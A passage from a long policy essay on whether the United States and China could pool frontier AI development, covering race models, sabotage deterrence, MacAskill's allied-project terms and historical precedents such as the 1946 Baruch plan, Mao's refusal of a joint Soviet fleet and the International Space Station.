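Sharing in stages would somewhat reduce the leader's risk, because it would risk only the latest installment each time. Frontier models become outdated within months, so a partner that left would soon have an old model, and would still need enough chips to run it. But training methods and experienced staff keep their value longer than any one model. Sharing in stages also protects the leader least near the end of the race, when the next model might be good enough to decide it. A partner could then gain more by leaving with that model than by waiting for another installment.

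### What models of the race assume

The worked example treats *r* as fixed, but racing can itself increase the danger. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models this effect. Several teams compete to build a transformative AI first. Each has some level of skill and chooses how much speed to give up for safety. The fastest team wins, and the less safety it chose, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster. Enmity, a number from 0 to 1, measures how much each team would mind a rival winning safely. At 0, a team wouldn't mind at all, and at 1, it would consider a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

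When two teams know each other's skill, the leader's level of safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader took any more care, the other team would be better off cutting corners to overtake it than letting it win. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.3, on a scale where full safety would set a team back by 1. With enmity at 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70 percent chance of disaster. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level and cuts the chance of disaster to 40 percent.

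The three researchers found that having more teams, or more enmity between them, can make disaster more likely, especially when cutting corners matters more than skill for winning. They were surprised to find that the danger also grows as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. These results depend on the assumptions that only one team can win and that safety precautions always slow a team down.

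In the model, a leader's credible promise to share the benefits would reduce enmity and make both sides more careful. But sharing know-how while the two programs remain separate would shrink the lead and leave the leader less room for caution. The model therefore supports a joint project that replaces the national programs, but not giving China a copy of the best American AI system.

Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful about cooperation. They accept the assumptions of people who want the United States to race, but argue that a race would still be self-defeating. In their illustration, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. A country that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. They call this a trust dilemma because each country wants to hold back if it expects the other to do so. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would race whatever the other did.

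With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks there is at least an 11 percent chance that its rival will too. The threshold is this low largely because a country that races alone gets only 2 points. If racing alone were worth 9 points, the threshold would rise to 50 percent, and if it were worth more than 10, racing would always be better. Katzke and Futerman justify the low payoff by arguing that even the winner would risk a great-power war, loss of control and the end of its own democracy. An American leader who expects to win safely would put the payoff much higher.

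They also describe a government that thinks building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of loss of control. It thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build the system instead, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction. The government builds the system because that seems less risky than holding back. Reliable evidence that China was holding back could reverse the decision by lowering the government's 20 percent estimate to below 10 percent.

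Katzke and Futerman argue for mutual restraint, and their reasoning doesn't transfer easily to pooling research. A country that discovers its rival is secretly racing has lost time but can restart its own program, whereas one that has shared its methods has also made its rival stronger. They concede that no realistic commitment could outweigh stakes as high as a state's survival, so they rely mostly on verification. Inspectors might detect that a country had betrayed a joint project, but they couldn't take back the knowledge it had gained.

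### Sabotage and preventive attack

A leader has a more self-interested reason to share if its rival can stop it from winning. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the United States and China are already in this position. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state that saw its rival nearing a monopoly on superintelligence could start by spying and secretly corrupting the model's training. If that failed, it could launch cyberattacks on the data centers' power and cooling, and eventually fire missiles at them. Burying the data centers to protect them would take three to five times as long as normal construction and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

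Fearon's 1995 paper explains why a trailing state might attack even if it didn't expect the leader to invade, because it would fear the peace terms it would have to accept once the leader had grown stronger. In his model, attack is rational if δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)², where p₁ and p₂ are the leader's chances of winning a war now and later, c is the harm war would do to the trailing state, and δ is how much the states value the future. The trailing state therefore attacks if it expects to lose a lot of power and the harm from war is small enough. Nuclear war would do it great harm, but covert sabotage might not. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, applies Fearon's theory to superintelligence and argues that there is a significant risk of war before any state builds it.

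Fearon adds that the rising state may avoid an attack by giving away some of the sources of its new strength. European powers once let their rivals take territory as compensation for their own gains. A joint project could also prevent an attack, because China would have little reason to sabotage data centers training its own models. In the worked example, there was no deal when *r* was 2 percent. If the race also carried a 10 percent chance of a war that destroyed the prize, and a joint project removed that chance, the two countries' combined demands would fall from 103 to 93 percent of the project's value.

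There are good reasons to doubt that China would attack. Mueller suggests that it might prefer to let American companies go first and then copy them, in which case sabotage would leave it with nothing to copy. Katzke and Futerman point out that a state might also hold back because it thought it could win the race itself. But the race would then be so close that the leader had no time to spare for safety, while a large American lead makes an attack more tempting.

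Even a credible threat of sabotage may not lead states to develop AI together. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the threat to obtain inspections and to deter each other from seeking a monopoly, while each keeps its own AI industry. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that such deterrence would slow both sides down. But if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which the paper argues would be dangerously unstable.

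Mueller lists joint development as one way to reassure a rival, but he also lists options that concede less, such as greater transparency or deliberately leaving data centers vulnerable. The threat of sabotage therefore gives the leader a strong reason to reassure its rival but a weaker reason to share its models.

### Cost and allied suppliers

Frontier AI is becoming expensive enough that even the United States might welcome partners. In his plan for Forethought, MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost about $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue. He also notes that allies could withhold equipment that American AI depends on, such as the machines that print advanced chips, or threaten to sell it to China.

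These reasons mainly support an allied project. China doesn't supply the most advanced chipmaking machines, and its money would help less than one might expect. On Goldman Sachs's projections for 2026, adding all of the big Chinese cloud companies' spending to that of their American counterparts would increase the total by only about 13 percent.

MacAskill admits that many of the threats allies could make are very unlikely today. He thinks they would become more plausible if governments believed that AGI was close, since countries left out might fear losing all their power. Cost, by contrast, would matter less as a reason to share if governments expected explosive growth, because they would pay far more to build AGI alone than if they thought AI was only as important as electricity.

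### Reagan's offer to share missile defense

An American president has previously offered to share a decisive military technology with the country's main rival. In March 1983, Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research program for a shield against nuclear missiles. Soviet leaders feared that the shield would let the United States attack without suffering retaliation. Reagan offered to share the technology once it worked. Sharing it would have protected both countries and preserved the balance between them.

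Reagan repeated his offer to share missile-defense technology when he met Mikhail Gorbachev in Reykjavik in October 1986. According to the American record of the meeting, Gorbachev said he couldn't take the offer seriously, because the United States wouldn't even share oil-drilling equipment, computer-guided machine tools or milking machines. Gorbachev wanted to confine the missile-defense program to the laboratory, Reagan refused, and the summit ended without an agreement.

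Reagan may well have been sincere when he promised to share the missile shield, but he couldn't guarantee it. He would leave office in January 1989, long before anyone could build the shield. A later president could have ignored the promise, and Congress or the Pentagon would probably have resisted it. Gorbachev also had tactical reasons to dismiss the offer, since he wanted to stop the program rather than join it. Fourteen months after Reykjavik, the two leaders signed a treaty that didn't require either to trust the other to hand over a future weapon. Instead, both sides agreed to destroy their intermediate-range missiles under mutual inspection.

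Unlike the missile defense Reagan offered to share with Gorbachev, frontier AI models already exist, so a president could send one to Beijing without asking China to trust his successors. China would still wonder whether American companies were keeping a better one. It would also notice, as Gorbachev did, what the United States refuses to sell. While Washington restricts China's access to advanced chips, it would struggle to convince China that it will share the models trained on them. To be believed, Washington would probably have to hand over something valuable first, such as the chips or a current frontier model, and it could not take the model back if China then walked away.

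## Whether the trailing state would accept junior status

If Washington did make Beijing a believable offer, it would almost certainly keep the larger share for itself, and China would have to decide whether to join as a junior partner. A country can be junior because it has fewer votes than the leader, because it has less access to the model (it might send the model questions but never hold the weights), or because it joins after others have written the rules. These don't always go together, since a country could join late and still get an equal vote, or have an equal vote and still depend on its rival's data centers.

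Junior status has material disadvantages, such as giving up the right to train the best models or relying on a rival for software that the army needs. The trailing state also loses standing, because it publicly accepts a lower rank. The leader can make up for the material disadvantages with chips or money, but money is less likely to restore standing and can make matters worse if the junior partner appears to have sold its rank.

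### MacAskill's terms for China

MacAskill's plan for Forethought sets out in unusual detail what China would get. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, and the eight allied founders would share 15 percent. All countries that stop frontier training would split another 10 percent, half equally and half by population. The project would sell the remaining 23 percent in stages to other countries and to companies, though companies would get no votes. If China bought everything on sale, it would have about 24 percent.

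Those votes would rarely decide anything. The United States could settle most questions alone with its majority. Major decisions, such as deploying a model, releasing its weights or expelling a country from the trading arrangements, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. Even if all the non-founders voted with China, they would have 33 percent of the votes, just too few to block a decision on their own.

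The founders would also keep the data centers, the shutdown switches and the pieces of the encrypted weights. China would have three choices.

| China's choice | What it could train | What it would get |
|---|---|---|
| Join | Runs above 10²⁷ operations only with the project's approval | Votes, profits in proportion to its investment, the right to buy advanced chips, and everything in the row below |
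| Stay out but stop frontier training | Nothing above 10²⁷ operations without permission | Restricted access to the models, trade in AI products, a small share of the profits, and a promise that members won't use AI to violate its sovereignty |
| Refuse to stop | Whatever it can | No AI-related trade with members |

The limit is about 50 times the computing that trained GPT-4, so Chinese companies could go on building smaller models.

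MacAskill argues briefly that other countries would accept junior status. If the United States would otherwise build AGI alone, countries that stayed out would have no control over it and fewer of its benefits, and at worst they could lose all their power. This argument is persuasive for New Zealand, which has no chance of building AGI itself, but less so for China, which might be able to.

Joining under these terms would also give China little of the protection the argument assumes. If Washington seized the American data centers after a breakthrough, the allied founders could use their shutdown switches and withhold their pieces of the weights, but China would have only the promise about its sovereignty. The treaty is also provisional, with members to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of building AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. China might therefore be negotiating its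 permanent place after giving up its own frontier program.

The offer might still be good enough on material grounds alone. In the worked example, China's minimum share was about 17 percent of the project's value, and China could buy a larger stake than that. But it would have to pay for its shares, so a 17 percent stake would be worth less to China than 17 percent of the project's value.

### The fleet that Mao refused to share

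In June 1958 China asked the Soviet Union for help designing modern submarines. The Soviet ambassador, Pavel Yudin, responded on 21 July by proposing a joint submarine fleet. He explained that Soviet ports had poor access to the open ocean, while China had a long coast and good harbors. Moscow also wanted a long-wave radio station in China to direct its submarines in the Pacific, and offered to pay 70 million rubles of the station's 110 million ruble cost.

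Mao Zedong summoned Yudin the next day and said that he had been too angry to sleep. In *Minutes of Conversation, Mao Zedong and Ambassador Yudin* (1958), a Chinese record, he complains that the Russians treated the Chinese as inferior, "dumb and careless". By his account, each country would own half of the fleet, but he still thought China would "play a minor role". He recalled that Stalin had controlled the harbor of Port Arthur, treated Manchuria and Xinjiang as a Soviet sphere of influence, and set up four jointly owned companies in China.

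Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, flew to Beijing to calm Mao. According to the Soviet record, *First Conversation between N.S. Khrushchev and Mao Zedong* (1958), he denied that Moscow had ever proposed a joint fleet and blamed Yudin for garbling his instructions. Mao replied that China would go without nuclear submarines for ten thousand years rather than share a fleet. He would let the Soviet navy use the radio station only if China paid for it and owned it. When Khrushchev kept offering a loan, Mao threatened not to build the station.

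Mao was therefore willing to give Moscow much of the military use it wanted. He also offered it every Chinese port in wartime, provided that Chinese forces could use Soviet ports in return. He turned down 70 million rubles to avoid sharing ownership of the station, which is strong evidence that standing mattered to him, though ownership also determines who can tell the other to leave. The dispute shows that an equal split on paper may not satisfy a weaker partner that remembers earlier joint ventures as a form of occupation.

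Mao had nevertheless admitted to Yudin that "we need Soviet aid". China was relying on the Soviet Union for 156 industrial projects, and he took care not to put those at risk. But China could wait for nuclear submarines, and it launched its first in 1970.

### Russia's two choices in space

Russia accepted junior status in 1993, when it joined the International Space Station. The United States, Europe, Canada and Japan had been working on a station under a 1988 agreement. Russia's space industry was losing state orders and badly needed foreign currency. Washington promised Russia $400 million over four years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S., Russia to Jointly Build Space Station*, and allowed it to launch more Western satellites. In return, Russia agreed not to sell missile technology to developing countries for military use. The Independent reported that this meant canceling a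 $400 million order from India, so the direct payments did little more than replace what Russia gave up.

Russia had better standing. Its space leaders had first suggested merging the two programs, and ESA's *Russia – a new partner in the international space station* (1994) announced that the existing partners had agreed to amend their agreements to include Russia. Leon Fuerth, an adviser to Vice President Al Gore who helped design the invitation, called the result a "partnership among equals, one of whom was in trouble".

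Fuerth was speaking to a workshop of specialists on Russia and foreign policy. *U.S.-Russian Cooperation in Human Space Flight* (Logsdon and Millar, 2001) collected their views for NASA. It lists helping Russia keep an emblem of great-power status among the American reasons for the invitation. One specialist called the station a "psychological fig leaf" for a country that knew how far behind it was. Another thought flattering Russia was a mistake, because Russia felt even more humiliated when American actions exposed its weakness. These are mostly American opinions about Russian motives, but the collection also includes reports of Russian critics complaining that the United States dominated the project. Russia stayed in despite these complaints.

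A quarter century later, the United States was planning Gateway, a small station that would orbit the Moon. In 2018 Dmitry Rogozin, head of the Russian space agency, said his country couldn't "play second fiddle" and would build its own transport system. RFE/RL reported his spokesman insisted within hours that Russia was still taking part. By October 2020 Rogozin was calling Gateway "too U.S.-centric" and saying Russia would probably not join on a large scale.

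Rogozin said he wanted the partners to make decisions collectively, as they did on the International Space Station. But as SpaceNews pointed out, NASA was already planning to run Gateway under the same agreement. The formal rules of the two projects were therefore much the same, but Russia was much less important to Gateway. From 2011 to 2020, only Russian spacecraft could carry crews to the station, whereas Gateway could go ahead without Russia. Relations had also been poor since the annexation of Crimea in 2014, so junior status may not have been the whole reason Russia rejected Gateway.

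Russia had plans for an alternative to Gateway. Rogozin pointed to Orel, a planned Russian crew spacecraft, and Foust's *A shifting balance of space cooperation?* describes a lunar research station that Russia and China proposed to build together over 15 years.

Need seems to have mattered most in these cases. Russia in 1993 risked losing its human spaceflight program, while China in 1958 and Russia in 2020 could refuse without much immediate harm. Having an alternative at home made refusal easier, even if it was years from completion. The Soviet Union's rejection of the American atomic plan in 1946, while it was building its own bomb, fits this pattern. The effect of prestige varied, since flying with the Americans helped Russia look like a great power in 1993, but a minor role in Gateway would have drawn attention to its decline. The cases are few, and none involved a technology as important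 as AI might become. Still, they suggest that a proud country will accept fewer votes if membership raises its rank and it has no other way to get what it needs.

### China's position today

China most resembles Russia in 1993 in its shortage of chips. The United States has between five and 16 times as much AI computing power as China, depending on how it is counted. MacAskill's terms would let China buy advanced chips that the United States now restricts, which would tempt the Chinese government if it expected its laboratories to stall. But the founders could later vote to cut China off, and by then China would have limited its own frontier training.

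In other respects China is much stronger than Russia was. Its best models are four to eight months behind, close enough for Beijing to believe it can catch up, as Chris McGuire said at a panel discussion that VOA reported. Even if mistaken, that belief could lead China to refuse junior status.

China's openly published models also strengthen its position. They make it a supplier of AI to other countries, which brings prestige, and they would weaken a trade embargo because people abroad could still download them. If China joined, its companies would need the project's approval to train any model above the limit, and China couldn't block a refusal.

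These terms also conflict with China's stated principles. Its *Global AI Governance Initiative* of 2023 says that all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. MacAskill's plan would instead turn the American advantage into a treaty right.

Official principles don't always predict what a government will sign. In the International Monetary Fund, China has about 6 percent of the votes, while the United States has about 16 percent and can veto major decisions alone. But China didn't have to stop running its own banks to join. It has also been a junior partner in Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation project, while continuing to develop its own system, BeiDou. MacAskill's plan wouldn't let China keep a separate frontier AI project to fall back on.

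China would therefore probably refuse these terms today. It might consider an offer that made it a founder, with its own piece of the weights, data centers in China and enough votes to block major decisions. The United States could keep its 52 percent and still give China the third of votes it would need to block them, but that would leave less than 15 percent for all other countries combined. The United States would also have to let China veto the deployment of a new model. China would be more willing to accept less if it fell much further behind, but that would also strengthen Trump's stated reason for refusing to share.

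### Middle powers

Countries such as Britain, France, India and the Gulf states have weaker alternatives. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) says that these countries face a choice. If they adopt American or Chinese AI, the supplier could steal their data or cut off their access. If they hold back, they fall behind economically and militarily. In October 2025 the six G7 countries other than the United States had computing power equal to 79,000 H100 chips, about a third of China's total and 7 percent of America's.

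Abecassis and colleagues want middle powers to build frontier AI together instead of becoming junior partners. They argue that a joint project could spend its money more cleverly than the leaders do, and that 87 of the 100 most cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure overstates the talent available, since it includes people who have left for American companies and would have to be persuaded to return. The proposal comes from 29 experts rather than from governments, and the project would need far more chips than these countries now have.

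Britain would probably accept MacAskill's terms. As a founder, it would have a shutdown switch and a piece of the weights, though only about 2 percent of the votes if the eight allies split theirs equally. France, India and the Gulf states aren't on his list of founders, so they would have to buy shares from the same 23 percent as China. The Gulf states have the money and no comparable program of their own to give up. France has its own AI company, Mistral, and has long valued strategic independence, so it would probably hold out for a founder's place. India might be the hardest to persuade, since it has always refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considers discriminatory.

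Countries that accept a lesser role in a project can see the leading partner change its direction, as happened with Gateway. Canada, Europe, Japan and the United Arab Emirates had all agreed to contribute. The Planetary Society's *'Ignition'* (2026) reported that NASA paused the station indefinitely in March 2026 to concentrate on a base on the Moon's surface. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said the agency would use its partners' commitments for the new plan, according to Daily Sabah's *NASA pivots to Moon base with $20B plan, puts Gateway on hold* (2026). A majority vote would give Washington similar freedom to change the direction of an AI project, except on major decisions.

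MacAskill suggests that allied governments form a coalition before negotiating with Washington, which would help them demand better terms. Whether they join the project would also affect China's decision, because if France, India and the Gulf states stayed out and kept trading with China, Beijing would lose much less by being excluded.

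## The 1946 plan to internationalize atomic energy

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to give up its lead. It proposed that an international authority take over the uranium, plants and research needed to make the bombs. The Soviet Union, its nearest rival, rejected the proposal and tested its own bomb in August 1949. This episode is the closest precedent for the choice that the United States and China would face over a joint AI project.

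The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated in the UN Atomic Energy Commission, which the General Assembly set up in January 1946. Its 12 members were the 11 countries then on the Security Council, plus Canada.

### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

To prepare the American position, a committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, recruited five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, chaired the group, and Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime head of the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, was the only physicist. They worked almost full-time for seven weeks and produced *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which rejected the most obvious solution, a ban on atomic bombs enforced by inspectors.

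The Acheson-Lilienthal Report rejected relying on inspection alone, mainly because making reactor fuel and making bombs involve mostly the same steps. Inspectors would have to watch everything closely. A single uranium separation plant would need 300 of them, and they would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of where scientists worked. They would also need to know as much as the people they were checking, since they could not look for a factory that worked on a principle unknown to them. Few good scientists would want such a job. And as long as countries owned the plants, each would suspect its rivals of cheating and have a reason to cheat first.

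The consultants therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would carry out the dangerous activities itself. It would start by taking control of the world's uranium, without which no chain reaction is possible. It would then run the plants that made bomb-grade material, and eventually it alone would do research on atomic explosives, so that no country could get ahead of it. Governments and companies would still do safer work under license, such as making medical tracers and running small research reactors.

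This arrangement would have made cheating much easier to spot. Because only the Authority could lawfully run a uranium-separation plant, any other such plant would have been a violation, and inspectors wouldn't have had to prove what its owner meant to do with it. The plan was also close to pooling, since rival states would have jointly controlled the research and shared the knowledge and energy it produced, though none would have received the bombs.

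The consultants mistakenly hoped that the Authority could "denature" nuclear fuel, making it useless for bombs but still good for power stations. They admitted that a skilled country could reverse the process. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), the fullest study of the episode written with AI in mind, calls the idea technically impossible and notes that other scientists criticized it within weeks.

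### Why the plants would be spread among countries

The Authority would have had no army capable of defending a plant against its host country, and the consultants thought that UN guards could be little more than a token. They proposed a "strategic balance", with similar plants and stockpiles in several countries. If the Soviet Union seized the plants on its territory, the United States could seize the plants on its own territory, and neither would start the new arms race with a lead.

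The protection depended on warning time. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan to the commission, estimated that a country could use a seized plant to make a bomb in 12 months, or less if it had prepared in secret. Other countries would need to notice the seizure at once and use those months to arm themselves. The consultants wanted the Authority to keep its stockpiles small and to design its plants so that converting them to make bombs would take as long as possible.

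But equal plants would not have made the two countries equally powerful. The United States could have used the 12 months far better, because its engineers had already built bombs and its air force had the planes to deliver them. The Soviet Union would still have gained a great deal. Baruch thought a country starting from nothing might need several years, and the plan would have put on Soviet territory the kind of plant the Soviets were then struggling to build.

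### Who would carry the risk in between

The plan would have taken years to carry out, and the order of the steps mattered as much as the final balance. Acheson's committee proposed that the United States disclose what it knew in four rounds. It would first explain enough science for other governments to judge the proposal. It would share most of the remaining science when the Authority was set up, industrial know-how when the Authority was ready to run plants, and the design of the bomb only at the end. The committee estimated that the first round might save an already well-equipped country one year out of five.

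Control over physical things would move in a similar order, from mines to plants to explosives. The consultants set no date for the United States to stop making bombs. They told American readers that if the plan collapsed at any point, the country would still be in a "favorable position" because its plants would be on American soil. They also thought the United States would lose its monopoly within five to 20 years whatever it did, so by accepting the plan it would give up only a temporary advantage.

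This sequence largely solved the leader's commitment problem, the fear that a partner would take what it had learned and leave, by shifting the risk to the Soviet Union. The Soviets would have had to open their mines to foreigners while the United States still had bombs and kept making more. If the United States had then withdrawn, it would have kept its weapons and learned where Soviet uranium came from.

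### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan, largely because conservatives in Congress trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and insisted on revising their work. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), his speech of 14 June, kept the Authority, the spread of plants and the transition by stages, but added two demands.

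Baruch wanted the treaty to fix punishments in advance for offenses such as possessing a bomb or seizing a plant run by the proposed international atomic authority, and he wanted no country to be able to veto them. Under the UN Charter, each of the Security Council's five permanent members could block action, including action against itself. Under his plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once the controls and punishments were working.

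According to a history by Los Alamos National Laboratory, the consultants had relied on transparency and cooperation, rather than immediate punishment, to enforce their plan. It was meant to make violations obvious early enough for other countries to respond as they chose.

Several Americans, including Acheson, thought the argument over the veto was pointless. Henry Wallace, the secretary of commerce, observed that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could do whatever they thought necessary, including going to war, whether or not the Security Council approved. But Baruch had told the American public that removing the veto for violations was essential, which left him little room to compromise.

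Wallace had a more serious complaint about the stages. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its scientific progress and American ignorance of its uranium, and that Baruch was asking to see both before the United States decided whether to continue the game. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto. Before Baruch, however, Barnard and colleagues had already made control of raw materials the Authority's first job, so their more generous version of the plan also contained the part that exposed the Soviet Union most.

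### The Soviet reply

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on 19 June with a draft treaty that reversed the order, putting disarmament before control. Countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. Within six months, each would pass its own laws to punish violators, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*. Committees under the Security Council, where the veto would still apply, would then discuss control.

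| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch's plan | Gromyko's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plants | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority owns or manages them | Countries keep them |
| American bombs | The US gives them up late, with no date set | The US gives them up once controls and punishments work | The US destroys them within three months |
| Violations | Early warning lets other countries respond | The treaty sets punishments that no country can veto | National courts punish people, and the Security Council acts subject to veto |

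Gromyko's plan was at least as one-sided as Baruch's. The United States, the only country with atomic bombs, would have had to destroy them before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building. Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians doubt the Soviets expected the United States to accept.

The Soviet Union nevertheless had substantial objections to the American plan, including its emphasis on inspection. In July Gromyko told the commission that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that only cooperation among nations could guarantee control, according to N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. The Soviet government also had reasons it was less likely to announce. Inspectors who mapped its atomic plants would be listing targets for American bombers, and Stalin did not want foreign missions in a closed country. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any scheme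 could have revealed enough to reassure the Americans without seeming to threaten the Soviet state's survival.

Moscow also expected the Authority to be an American organization in practice. The United States and its friends had a majority in the commission, the Security Council and the General Assembly, so the veto was the Soviet Union's only formal protection. The Soviet Union would have had one vote among many in a body that owned its uranium mines, which is a severe case of the problem of junior status.

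The third objection was to the transition. *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, asked why the United States should keep making bombs through most of it. According to a United Nations record, Gromyko told the Security Council that the commission's proposals were "one-sided" and came from a wish to secure a monopoly for one country. He added that such a monopoly couldn't last, as the American consultants had also written.

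The commission adopted its report on 30 December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report put the ban on atomic weapons inside a wider treaty on control, but Gromyko was still asking for an early ban that morning, according to Columbia Journalism School's *1946*. The vote did not settle the matter, because any plan needed Soviet consent and the abstention showed that it was not coming. The talks continued without result, and the UN dissolved the commission in 1952.

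### What both governments did meanwhile

On 1 July, 17 days after Baruch's speech, the United States exploded an atomic bomb over a fleet of old warships at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. It exploded another underwater on 25 July. Zaidi and Dafoe attribute the tests partly to rivalry between the navy and the air force over who would control atomic weapons. If so, the tests were not mainly a message to Moscow, but they did little to help Baruch persuade anyone that his country was ready to give up the bomb.

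Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August. It moved the American program from military to civilian control, which most scientists wanted, but it also restricted sharing atomic information with other countries until Congress was satisfied that international safeguards worked. Even Britain, which had merged its own program into the American one during the war, lost access. A Soviet official who read the Act would have seen that Congress could delay the disclosures Baruch was promising.

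The fight over the Act hurt the international plan in other ways. Republicans who sided with the military on domestic control also tended to join it in opposing international control. Scientists were the plan's most effective supporters, but they spent much of 1946 lobbying about the domestic law.

Stalin, meanwhile, was building a bomb as fast as he could. He had sped up the Soviet program after Hiroshima and decided to copy the American design. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, had passed secrets to the Soviets, and the US government had published a technical history of its project, which the Soviet secret police translated and printed in 30,000 copies. Soviet scientists started their first reactor on 25 December 1946, five days before the commission voted. Both countries therefore had full national programs running while they negotiated.

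### Whether any version could have worked

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning that any one of several causes would have been enough. American generals wanted the bomb because the Red Army was much larger than the Western forces in Europe. Many officials expected the monopoly to last for years and give them leverage over Moscow. The two governments were also quarreling over Poland, Germany and Iran. On the Soviet side, Gromyko said four decades later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb.

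A recollection that old is weak evidence by itself, but documents from the time support it. The University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet papers, shows that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely without necessarily believing that an agreement was possible or even desirable.

Others think the governments missed a chance. An article in the bulletin of the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, said that when the commission failed, the world lost its last chance to return to having no nuclear weapons. The United States had so few bombs at the time that it couldn't have hidden a significant number. It had 13 at the end of 1947, and by 1959 the world had more than 10,000. Disarmament would therefore have been easier to verify in the 1940s than at any time since, but that isn't evidence that Stalin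 or Truman wanted it.

Zaidi and Dafoe identify drastic changes that might have produced a deal. Stalin might have died in 1945 and left more accommodating successors. The two countries might have been equal in both atomic and conventional weapons, which would have made a symmetrical bargain easier. Or the United States might have forced the Soviet Union to stop. Some American generals favored a preventive war, but the public was tired of fighting, the air force didn't know where the Soviet plants were, and the Red Army could have overrun Europe in response.

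Historians also disagree about whether the American offer was sincere. The original report's writers seem to have believed in it. Baruch's motives are harder to judge, but Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that he wanted credit as an author, protection for the United States if Moscow cheated, and freedom for private business in the atomic industry. They also cite historian Shane Maddock's harsher view that Baruch designed the plan as propaganda. In their account, by mid-1946 the administration had lost whatever hope it had and was negotiating mainly so that the Soviet Union would be blamed for the failure.

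Baruch's sincerity probably didn't decide the outcome. His revisions made the plan easier to reject, but the consultants' version also required the Soviet Union to open up while the United States kept its bombs, and Stalin had already committed himself to building his own. Neither leader feared an arms race enough to agree to international control. Most American officials looked no more than a decade ahead and expected to win one, and Stalin does not appear to have feared one either.

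The plan's failure has led some people to favor smaller steps for AI. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) notes that the much weaker IAEA followed in 1957 and suggests that targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. That fits what governments have signed. But the IAEA did not stop the superpowers from building tens of thousands of weapons, so its record offers little reassurance to anyone who wants a joint project to end a race.

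### How AI differs

The largest difference today is that the rival is much closer. American officials in 1946 argued over whether their monopoly would last five years or 20, while the best Chinese AI models are only months behind. The United States would therefore give away less by sharing now. China also needs a deal less than the Soviet Union did, and the Soviet Union still refused. But it is easier to avoid a sequence of steps that leaves one country exposed for years when both have something of similar value to hand over at each stage.

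Private companies own most of what a joint AI project would need. In 1946 contractors ran the bomb plants, but the US government owned them and could have transferred them by treaty. Today it would have to buy out, compel or persuade OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Zaidi and Dafoe expect private developers to keep advancing the science whatever governments do. Even in 1946, when the atomic industry hardly existed, Baruch softened the plan to give private business a larger role.

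AI models can also be copied, which changes the last stage most. Inspectors can count the bombs a government has left after it gives some up, but a government that hands over its model weights can keep a copy on a few disks, and nobody could prove that it had deleted every one. However, copying makes it easy to give each partner the same model, so the balance that the consultants sought would depend mostly on chips. Chips are the nearest thing AI has to uranium, because they are physical and scarce. But most uranium was still in the ground in 1946, whereas companies have already installed millions of advanced chips.

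Zaidi and Dafoe wrote in 2021 that AI was far more open than atomic science had been. That is now only partly true, since the leading American companies keep the weights of their best models secret.

The consultants' plan depended on separating dangerous activities from safe ones. They could do this because medical tracers and bombs require very different materials and plants. By contrast, a single training run produces a frontier model that can find flaws in a company's software for the company or for an attacker. Treaty drafters have instead used the size of the training run as the dividing line, but a limit on size restricts useful models along with dangerous ones.

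Handing over that work would also cost far more than handing over atomic plants would have in 1946. Nobody was selling atomic power then, so a country that gave its plants to the Authority would have lost hoped-for benefits but no current income. AI companies already sell their models.

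## Which technologies rival states have pooled

The atomic plan, under which two rivals would have shared the most powerful weapon either had ever seen, failed. Rivals have since worked together on other advanced technologies, including fusion energy and a space station. One explanation is that rivals pool a technology only when it won't soon give anyone a military or commercial advantage. If that is right, frontier AI is a very poor candidate for pooling.

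A technology has high strategic value if it either adds to military power or earns money within a few years, and if a partner could also leave the project and use what it learned without the others. The last condition matters because a partner that needs the others to make the technology work has little to gain by leaving.

A fair test of a shared technology's value has to go by what officials believed when they agreed to share it, since it would be circular to decide afterwards that whatever rivals shared can't have been worth much.

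### Fusion

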